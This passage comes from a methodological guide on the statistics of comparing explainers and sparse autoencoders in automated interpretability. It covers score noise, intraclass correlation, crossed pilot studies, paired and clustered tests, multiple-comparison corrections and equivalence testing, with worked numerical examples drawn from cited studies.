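The choice of text also affects scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random text than on a mixture of random text and each feature's strongest examples, though SAE features still beat the alternatives on random text. A claim about how well descriptions work across all of a feature's activity needs text from that whole range.

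### The smallest difference of interest

The limit for judging two methods practically equal should be the smallest gap that would change a decision. If explainer B costs a tenth as much as A, a team might accept a loss of 0.02 in fuzzing score but not 0.05. The team can use the same limit to choose the sample size.

The limit should be in the units of one named score. The largest gap Van der Ben and colleagues found between SAE designs on Pythia was d = −0.44, on simulation, but the same two designs differed by 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity. A researcher who picks the score after seeing the results can choose whichever one supports the preferred answer.

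When no practical decision determines the smallest difference that matters, a baseline can help. For explainers, a natural baseline is a description of another feature. Chen tested this on 49 features with ordinary text windows, and the average simulation score was 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A gap of 0.03 between explainers is therefore about a tenth of the 0.318 that the correct descriptions added.

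Dictionaries need a different baseline, because a description can be accurate even when the feature is uninteresting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with those from randomised networks. An effect can be large compared with chance but small compared with the result from a network that has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs from trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on four versions of each model: the normal model, the model before any training, and two with weights replaced by random noise, one of which kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every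 token. They then scored 100 random features per SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and randomised curves were further apart in the smaller models.

Many of the high scores seem to have been deserved. For one feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the top examples all contained the word "papers", which the description correctly identified. Features from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score does not capture much of what makes the features different, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

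The overlap also doesn't rule out a modest gap in any one layer. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, two samples of 100 features have a minimum detectable effect of 0.059, so a comparison could miss a smaller gap. A large gap is unlikely because the pattern recurs across several layers, but most of the experiments used a single seed.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder holds their directions. One baseline froze the encoder at random values, and another did the same to the decoder. A third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. For each SAE, they scored 200 randomly chosen features on 100 texts each. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for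 the soft-frozen one.

With the same assumed standard deviation, the 95% interval for that gap of 0.02 runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. The interval is based on a single training run, so it leaves out variation between seeds. The other tests used three seeds. The fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, which tests whether editing features changes one fact without disturbing others. The abstract's word "match" is therefore too strong for the baselines as a group.

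I also doubt that the soft-frozen SAE is random enough to represent no learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, which is very high in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 partly answers this objection, since it lowered sparse probing only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. But Korznikov and colleagues did not report description scores for that version. The frozen-encoder baseline did much worse on descriptions: only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

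Even so, holding an SAE's directions near random ones lowers the score by about 0.02, which is a useful warning against reading too much into small gaps. Suppose a new SAE design scores 0.91 and an old one 0.90, with enough features to make the difference certain. A language model can predict the new design's features slightly better from their descriptions, which may matter to someone who needs labels. But the difference is poor evidence that the new design has found more of what the model under study learned. A larger gap could also mislead if the new design has more single-word features, which are easy to describe.

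Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new design and comparing the gaps on each score. This check is sensible, but it needs many features because comparing each design's advantage over its own baseline involves four dictionaries. With 200 features from each and a standard deviation of 0.15, the MDE is 0.059, about three times the gap between their trained and soft-frozen SAEs.

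## Measuring the noise with a pilot study

The calculations so far have assumed that the differences between two explainers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across features. A pilot study replaces this guess with a measurement. The researcher scores a small set of features several times, changing something each time, and works out how much of the spread comes from each source.

### Where the spread comes from

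Van der Ben and colleagues had a language model describe one feature of Pythia-160M five times. Each time, the model saw a different random selection of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly. The five descriptions were nearly identical, and all of them mentioned equations and algebra. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The scores therefore need to be checked even when the descriptions agree.

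Scores vary for several reasons:

- Features differ. Some are easier to describe than others and would score higher however often the researcher measured them.
- Draws differ. A new selection of texts can change the description, the test, or both.
- The explainer and scorer are partly random. As Wang points out, this noise persists even if the researcher fixes the random seed or lowers the model's temperature.
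- Pipeline conditions, such as the corpus or the wording of the prompt, affect every feature in a run.

A pilot study can separate the sources of randomness by repeating more or less of the process. Rescoring the same description on the same texts isolates the scorer's randomness. Generating a new description from the same texts adds the explainer's randomness, and using new texts adds the variation from which texts are drawn. Subtracting each variance from the next gives the variance due to each added source.

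### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' true scores, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score over repeated measurements. If the two are equal, the ICC is 0.5.

To estimate it, the researcher scores each feature K times. Let W be the variance of the K scores within a feature, averaged over features, and let B be K times the variance of the features' average scores. Then:

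ICC = (B − W) / (B + (K − 1)W)

If the features did not really differ, noise alone would make B about equal to W, and the ICC estimate would be close to zero. It can even be slightly negative. By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything lower is poor.

Van der Ben and colleagues calculated ICCs for features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model, using 100 to 267 features per condition. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

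- the draw, with five selections of texts
- the corpus, which was the Pile (the SAEs' own training data), C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or computer code
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with the original description and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

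| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a description made little difference to simulation or detection. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have kept the difference small. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

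The ICCs for draws and for the corpus are all poor. Those for the corpus are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code may correctly get a different score on Wikipedia. But this does not explain the unstable scores that van der Ben and colleagues found between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

The rankings were no better. With 239 features, two draws' top tens would share an average of 0.4 features by chance. On Pythia, the overlap was 0.8 times that for simulation, 1.7 times for purity, 2.1 times for detection and 6.2 times for fuzzing. After paraphrasing, by contrast, about nine of the top ten features by detection stayed in the top ten.

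Small tests probably explain much of this. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating texts per feature, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, nearly as much as the standard deviation across features within a draw (about 0.05 to 0.06). Average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, which leaves little room for stable differences between features. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts of each kind, so a pipeline like theirs may well have higher ICCs.

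Changing the corpus also left some features without activating texts. Of the 258 Pythia features with an activating text in at least one corpus, only 190 had one in all four. For Apertus, 189 of 264 did. Many of the remaining features had fewer than the ten activating texts the explainer was supposed to receive. A pilot that compares corpora therefore mostly measures features common enough to appear in all of them.

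### Averages are steadier than single features

A low ICC makes it unsafe to claim that one feature is more interpretable than another. It matters much less for the average over many features, because independent errors largely cancel.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran a standard set of evaluations five times on each of four SAEs, using different random seeds. One of the evaluations scores descriptions of 1,000 features, much as detection does. Its average score had a standard deviation between runs of 0.003 to 0.004 when each run picked new features, and 0.002 to 0.003 when every run used the same ones.

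Van der Ben and colleagues' simulation averages were much less steady. On Pythia, the average over roughly 240 features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so independent noise cannot explain the gap. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus as on Pythia. This could happen if, for example, the random seed selected the same positions in every feature's list of texts.

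A shift like this acts as a pipeline condition, and adding features does not reduce it. It also helps explain the negative ICCs, because the formula above counts a shift shared by all features as noise within each feature. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, removing the shift would raise the simulation ICC on Pythia from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still poor.

A shift that affects all the scores in a draw does the most harm when two methods are scored on different draws. If one paper scored explainer A on the first of those draws and another scored explainer B on the second, A would seem far better even if the two were identical. If both explainers use the same draw, any shift that affects them equally cancels out. The same is true of corpora. Pythia's average simulation score fell from 0.71 on the Pile to 0.57 on computer code, but we can't tell from this drop whether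 the gap between two explainers would change.

### Does the pipeline matter more than the SAE design?

Van der Ben and colleagues' main conclusion is that pipeline choices account for more of the variance than SAE design does. They compared three designs on each model: a standard SAE; BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For detection on Pythia, they attribute 60% of the variance to the corpus, 20% to the draw and 1% to the design.

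These percentages are a poor guide to comparing averages. Features in different SAEs do not match, so the effect of design can appear only as a difference between averages. The shares for corpus and draw seem to include changes in individual features, which largely cancel in an average. The published averages allow a fairer comparison. For Pythia, the standard deviations between run averages are:

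| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.239 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.127 |
| Corpus | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| SAE design | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

On this measure, design mattered about as much as the corpus for detection, and somewhat more for simulation and purity. The draw dominated simulation and purity but hardly affected the other two scores. Van der Ben and colleagues are right that comparing scores from different papers is risky, but their results are weaker evidence against comparing two SAEs run through the same pipeline.

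The figures for design are very rough. With only three designs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Each design also had only one SAE per model, so differences between designs include any differences between training runs.

No SAE design consistently did best. Matryoshka had the lowest simulation average on Pythia (0.60) and the highest on Apertus (0.68). On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two designs averaged 0.62, a Cohen's d of about 0.7, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the effects on Apertus as small. This gap may have little to do with design, because the same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus and explainer, averaged 0.69 in the corpus experiment and 0.62 in the explainer experiment.

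### The variance of a difference in means

Suppose a researcher compares explainers A and B on n features, with K draws per feature, under C pipeline conditions. The difference between their scores for feature i on draw k under condition c is:

d = Δ + fᵢ + g_c + eᵢₖ

Δ is the average gap the researcher wants to know. The term fᵢ is how far feature i departs from that gap, with variance σ_d². The term g_c is the effect of the condition on the gap, with variance τ². The term eᵢₖ is the noise that changes with each measurement, with variance σ_e².

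The estimated gap is the average of all these differences. Averaging independent values divides their variance by the number of values. The average contains n feature effects, nK noise terms and C condition effects, so:

Var(difference in means) = σ_d²/n + σ_e²/(nK) + τ²/C

K is the total number of draws per feature across the study, spread evenly over the conditions. A condition may also change the gap more for some features than for others, and the formula includes this variation in the noise. This is accurate when each feature has one draw per condition.

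The first two terms correspond to Wang's data noise and prediction noise, and both shrink as the researcher adds features. The third term doesn't shrink with more features, because it depends on how much the gap between the methods varies across conditions. Changes that raise or lower both scores equally don't affect it. If A beat B by 0.05 on the Pile, 0.04 on C4, 0.02 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on code, τ would be about 0.02, ignoring the noise in those four averages.

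Van der Ben and colleagues compared two explainers on one corpus, and four corpora with one explainer, so their data are not enough to estimate τ for explainers. That would require testing both explainers on several corpora.

### A floor that more features cannot lower

With a single condition, τ²/C equals τ². If τ is 0.02, the standard error is then at least 0.02 and the MDE is at least 2.8 × 0.02 = 0.056, even with every feature in the dictionary. The next table shows the MDE when τ is 0.02 and the feature and noise variances add up to 0.15², with one draw per feature and the features divided evenly among the conditions.

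| Features | 1 condition | 4 conditions | 16 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| 400 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

A study with 400 features and four conditions can detect a smaller gap than one with 10,000 features and a single condition. The table treats τ as known, so a researcher who had to estimate it from four conditions would need a larger gap to reach significance.

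A researcher cannot estimate τ from one condition, because every difference contains the same g_c, which cannot be distinguished from Δ. The researcher can either limit the claim to that condition or calculate how large τ would have to be for the gap to lose significance. For example, a gap of 0.05 from 400 features has a standard error of 0.0075 if the condition is fixed. For a claim about conditions in general, the gap would no longer be significant if τ were above about 0.024.

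### Running a crossed pilot

In a crossed pilot, the researcher scores every feature with both methods under every condition. Suppose the pilot has 50 features and four corpora. In each corpus, both explainers describe each feature from the same new draw, and the researcher subtracts B's score from A's. The result is a grid with 50 rows, four columns and one difference in each cell. The calculation takes four steps:

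1. Average each row and each column.
2. Multiply the variance of the row averages by 4, and call the result F.
3. Multiply the variance of the column averages by 50, and call the result M.
4. From each cell, subtract its row average and its column average, then add the overall average. Square these leftovers, add them up and divide by 49 × 3 = 147. Call the result R.

The variance components are then:

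- σ_e² = R
- σ_d² = (F − R)/4
- τ² = (M − R)/50

For example, if R is 0.0125, F is 0.0525 and M is 0.0325, then σ_e² is 0.0125, σ_d² is 0.01 and τ is 0.02. σ_e² and σ_d² add up to 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 assumed earlier.

The estimate of τ is the weakest part of the pilot. In this example, its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.09 because it rests on only four corpora. Using eight corpora with 25 features would take the same number of scores and reduce the upper end to about 0.06. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the choice of corpus doesn't matter, and it is safer to plan the main study for a range of τ values. Chanin similarly warns that with five repeated runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

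Van der Ben and colleagues propose a simpler pilot called a stability check. The researcher repeats the evaluation while varying one factor, usually the draw. The evaluation passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap between the top features is at least twice the chance level. This is a sensible check for anyone who plans to pick out individual features. If it fails, averaging several draws per feature can help. For detection on Pythia, where the ICC is 0.18, the averaged scores would need about 14 draws per feature to reach an ICC of 0.75.

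The check is less useful for comparing methods. In the example above, the ICC of the differences is 0.01/0.0225, or 0.44, so the evaluation would fail the check, although 400 features would give a standard error of only 0.0075 within one condition. An evaluation could also pass when its only corpus favours one explainer, because each explainer's ranking of the features stays the same if the corpus adds the same amount to all of A's scores.

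They also propose a minimum reporting checklist, which includes the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The scorer, the number of test texts per feature and the SAE's training seed would also be worth reporting.

### When the training seed is a condition

The seed sets an SAE's random starting weights. It matters for claims about a way of training SAEs, which have to hold across seeds.

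*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the seed changed. Each had 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one by cosine similarity, once using their encoder directions and once using their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

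Some features without a match had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. A sample of features from one dictionary therefore represents only what that training run found, and another run would have found many different features.

Average scores can still be similar when SAEs learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's and the model was different. Features that almost never reappeared had lower detection scores and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Together, these features covered much the same region of activation space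 in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided that region differently. If every run has a similar share of these features, the runs' average scores should be similar too.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set-up, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Average description scores changed only moderately, and more data sometimes lowered them. The overlap between two SAEs' features is therefore a poor guide to the difference in their average scores.

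Chanin directly measured how the seed affects average scores by training four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scoring them at nine points during training. For description scores, the version accounted for 16% of the variance, the seed for 11%, and changes during training for 72%. Chanin treats the 16% as weak evidence of a real difference between versions. On sparse probing with a single feature, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the version for 5%, and a different version scored best with each seed. All these percentages are imprecise because they come from only three seeds.

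When a study compares two training methods with S separately trained SAEs for each, the third term of the variance formula becomes 2σ_s²/S, where σ_s is the standard deviation of the average score across seeds. Even if σ_s were 0.01, a study with one SAE per method would have an MDE of at least 0.04, twice the gap in description scores that Korznikov and colleagues found between their trained and soft-frozen SAEs.

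## Choosing the test and the interval

After measuring the noise, a researcher has to choose a test before calculating the sample size. Power depends on the standard error and on how many standard errors the gap must reach to be significant, and the test affects both. If a researcher plans for a paired test and then analyses the scores as separate samples, or plans one comparison and then makes 45, the study will have much less power than intended.

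### Which test fits which design

| Design | Test | Meaning of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Two explainers, same features, graded scores | Paired t-test or permutation test | The average scores differ |
| The same, with a few extreme differences | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences, ranked by size, lean one way |
| Two dictionaries with unmatched features | Welch's t-test | The average scores differ |
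| The same, with extreme scores | Mann-Whitney test | Features from one dictionary tend to outscore features from the other |
| Two methods, same items, yes/no outcomes | McNemar's test | One method succeeds more often |
| Features scored under several corpora or scorers | Mixed-effects model | The average gap differs from zero, allowing for features and conditions |

### Eight features by hand

Here are invented fuzzing scores for two explainers on the same eight features.

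| Feature | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.117 | 0.148 | 0.057 |

The two analyses use the same scores and the same gap of 0.06:

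| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | √(0.117²/8 + 0.148²/8) = 0.067 | 0.057/√8 = 0.020 |
| Gap divided by standard error (t) | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| p-value | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 95% interval | −0.08 to 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

The p-values and intervals come from the t-distribution. With eight pairs, the interval is the gap plus or minus 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Pairing helps this much because the two sets of scores correlate at 0.94. If they correlated at 0.5, the paired standard error would be 0.048. In the language-model evaluations that Wang examined, the variance of the difference between two models was usually close to the variance of one model's scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Scores from explainers that share most of their prompt might correlate more strongly, but this needs to be checked in a pilot study.

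Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers publish the correlation along with each method's standard error. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error themselves:

paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

A permutation test works like the randomization test for BLEU, but it swaps the two explainers' scores on a feature, which reverses the sign of the difference. Eight features allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of swaps. In eight of them, the average difference is at least 0.06 in either direction, so p is 8/256, or 0.031. With hundreds of features, a computer tries a random sample of the combinations. With a sample of 10,000, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002.

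The paired bootstrap redraws whole features, keeping each feature's two scores together. As *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) explains, a permutation test simulates the case of no difference, whereas the bootstrap estimates how much the observed difference would vary. The bootstrap is therefore a natural way to get an interval, particularly for a score that is not a simple average. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages in large samples. In the example, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.019 instead of 0.020 because it in effect divides by 8 where the usual formula divides by 7, a gap that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

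### The case against Wilcoxon

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. In the example it also gives p = 0.031. Researchers often choose it for skewed scores because one very large difference counts only as the highest rank.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on 90 features and loses by 0.18 on the other ten. The average gap is zero, but the Wilcoxon test favours A with a p-value far below 0.0001. A does win on most features, but reporting that it has the higher average score would be wrong. The Mann-Whitney test has a similar drawback for unmatched dictionaries, since a dictionary with a few excellent features can have the higher average and still lose most head-to-head comparisons.

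Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, measured how often each paired test gives a wrong result. They studied search engines, which researchers compare by scoring two systems on the same search topics. They fitted statistical models to real systems' scores, used the models to generate scores for new topics, and calculated more than 500 million p-values. Because they set the true averages, they knew which significant results were false.

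With 50 topics and no true difference, the t-test and the permutation test each gave a false positive 5% of the time, as intended. A bootstrap test that shifts the resampled averages to centre on zero gave one 5.9% of the time. The Wilcoxon test and the sign test, which only counts wins, gave too many false positives, and for most measures the problem grew with the number of topics. The t-test had about as much power as the Wilcoxon test, so there was little reason to use the Wilcoxon test instead.

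Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for averages and the permutation test for other statistics. They studied search engine scores on at most 100 topics, but many of those scores were bounded and skewed, as explanation scores often are. The paired t-test is a sensible default for comparing explainers. The Wilcoxon test is a useful second analysis, and if the two disagree, the researcher should plot the paired differences.

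### Clustered scores

All these tests assume that the observations are independent. Miller shows what happens when they come in groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − mean)(sⱼ − mean)]

Here SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

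Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

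DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones (9,622/3.05²). RACE-H also groups its questions by passage but hardly needed the correction, so the effect of grouping has to be measured in each case.

To compare two models, the researcher applies the same formula to the differences between their scores. The correction works less well in small samples, where clustered intervals were still too narrow in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

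### Treating texts or tokens as the sample

In a comparison of explainers, each feature is a cluster. Suppose two explainers describe 25 features, and a scorer tests each description on the same 200 texts per feature. The resulting 5,000 rows are far from independent, because a bad description will fail on many of its 200 texts. A test run on all the rows should therefore not treat them as independent.

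As before, let the gap be 0.03 and the standard deviation of the differences across features be 0.15. Suppose also that on 20% of the texts, exactly one of the two explainers leads to the right answer.

| | 5,000 texts as the sample | 25 features as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.0063 | 0.03 |
| p-value for a gap of 0.03 | 0.000002 | 0.32 |
| False positives if there is no true gap | 68% | 5% |

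This mistake is easier to make with simulation and fuzzing because, as van der Ben and colleagues note, both methods work at the token level. With 32 tokens per text, the same 25 features would give 160,000 rows. Extra texts make each feature's score more precise, but they don't add features.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per feature for each explainer and run the paired test on the 25 differences. A cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole features with all their texts, does much the same. Kaplan uses this approach, redrawing each question together with all its paraphrases. McNemar's test suits one yes/no outcome per feature, such as whether a description passes a fixed standard, but not 200 answers from each feature pooled together.

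For a claim about a training method, the cluster is the separately trained dictionary instead of the feature.

### Mixed-effects models for crossed designs

When the same features are tested on several corpora or with several scorers, the scores are clustered both by feature and by condition (the corpus or scorer). A mixed-effects model accounts for this by estimating the average gap along with the variation between features, the variation between conditions and the remaining noise. The equation for the crossed pilot, d = Δ + fᵢ + g_c + eᵢₖ, is a simple model of this kind.

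With that pilot's variance components, the average gap across 50 features and four corpora has a standard error of 0.019. A t-test on all 200 differences would give 0.011. A mixed-effects model gives the same answer as the hand calculation when the grid is complete, and it also works when cells are missing, for example because some features have no activating texts in one corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues used this type of model to divide up the variance in their scores.

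The statistical model has to allow the gap between explainers to vary across features and conditions. If it only allows features to differ in difficulty, the standard error will usually be too small. Messing similarly treats item-judge and prompt-judge interactions as separate sources of error.

In a report for the US standards agency NIST (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) compared mixed-effects models with simple averages on real and simulated benchmarks. They advise evaluators to say whether they are estimating accuracy on the benchmark's questions or on a wider population of questions, because the two need different estimates of uncertainty. They favour mixed-effects models partly because these also show how difficult each question is, but the benefits depend on specifying the model well.

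### Ten explainers make 45 comparisons

Ten explainers form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 2.25 false positives on average, and the chance of at least one would be roughly 60%. Using four scores would raise the number of comparisons to 180.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/45, the second with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researcher finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/45, then counts the k smallest as significant.

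Suppose the five smallest of 45 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0030, 0.0041 and 0.0052, four more lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, nine comparisons are significant. Five remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because 0.0052 is below 0.05 × 5/45 = 0.0056. Two remain significant under Holm, because 0.0030 is above 0.05/43 = 0.0012. Holm is the better choice when the paper will name a winner, and Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a first screening.

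The correction can change published rankings. In the nine-model exam comparison that Chandrahas reanalysed, three gaps failed Holm's test, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Judging from the published accuracies, their unadjusted p-values were between about 0.02 and 0.03, so all three would have passed without the correction.

Correction also raises the required sample size. For 80% power at Holm's strictest threshold, the true gap must be about 4.1 standard errors instead of 2.8, so detecting the same gap takes roughly twice as many features. A researcher who only wants to know whether nine new explainers beat an existing one can plan nine comparisons instead of 45 and needs fewer additional features.

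### A verdict that depended on the number of neurons

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) is an early example of a statistically tested comparison. It studied two probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word, such as its tense, from a model's activations. The Linear probe separates the classes with a weighted sum of activations. The Gaussian probe assumes that each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution. Each probe has its own method for ranking neurons by importance.

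Linear and Gaussian probes were run on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, and their accuracies were compared with the Wilcoxon test. When each probe used its own neuron ranking, Gaussian was significantly more accurate with the top 10 or 50 neurons, and Linear was significantly more accurate with the top 150.

The number of neurons was a setting of the experiment, not the sample size, which was 156 combinations each time. A larger sample would not have settled which probe is better overall, because the answer seems to change with the number of neurons. A paper that tested only 10 neurons and one that tested only 150 could have reported different winners, both with significant results.

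Some caution is needed with the p-values because the main table covers 90 one-sided tests at the 5% level, with no correction described. If there were no differences, four or five tests would be significant by chance. Far more were significant, so most of the findings are probably real, but the borderline ones are doubtful. The 156 combinations are also clustered, since each pairing of language and property appears at three layers. Averaging over layers would leave 52 accuracies per probe, from only nine languages.

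### Stopping when the result looks good

Adding features until the result is significant is another form of multiple comparison. Suppose two explainers are equally good, and a researcher tests the difference in their scores after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 features, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is about 14%, not 5%. With 20 equally spaced tests, it is about 25%.

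Researchers who want to test before all the data are in can use a stricter threshold for each test. With five equally spaced tests, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. A confidence sequence allows checking after every feature, because its intervals are wide enough to hold at all sample sizes at once. Researchers can also stop when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the size of the gap between explainers. This causes much less bias than stopping at a significant result, because the decision to stop does not depend on which explainer is ahead.

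### Testing a claim of no difference

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the methods differ by at least the smallest difference of interest, whereas an ordinary test assumes no difference. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that A is better by that much and one to rule out that B is. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can call the methods practically equal. This is equivalent to the interval check from the 25- and 400-feature example, but with a 90% interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

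For example, suppose 400 features give a gap of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.0075, and the limit is 0.02. The 90% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.017, so the explainers are equivalent by this standard. If the limit were 0.01, the result would be inconclusive.

*C2R* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, reports that the change "does not significantly affect interpretability", based on 128 features from each SAE and 15 test texts per feature. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the gap between two SAEs is 0.019. For an equivalence test to have 80% power when the true gap is zero, its equivalence limit must be about 2.9 standard errors, or 0.055. The study could therefore easily miss a loss of 0.03. With only 15 texts per feature, the real standard deviation may be higher than 0.15. The result is weak evidence that the change does not harm interpretability.

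### What evalci covers

Software now handles much of this. Chandrahas's evalci (2026), a free Python library for comparing language models, takes a table with one row per item and returns the gap, an interval and a p-value. It offers permutation, bootstrap and McNemar tests, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, and a cluster bootstrap. With 12 items or fewer, its paired permutation test tries every combination of swaps, so it would reproduce the p-value of 0.031 in the eight-feature example.

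The library's documented comparison function takes no cluster labels, so interpretability researchers need to average over the texts within each feature first, or pass the differences to the separate clustering function. The sample-size calculator is built for yes/no accuracy, not graded scores. Chandrahas describes no Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney tests, mixed-effects models, equivalence tests or corrections for optional stopping. Urbano and colleagues advise against the kind of bootstrap test the library offers, so the permutation test is the better option.

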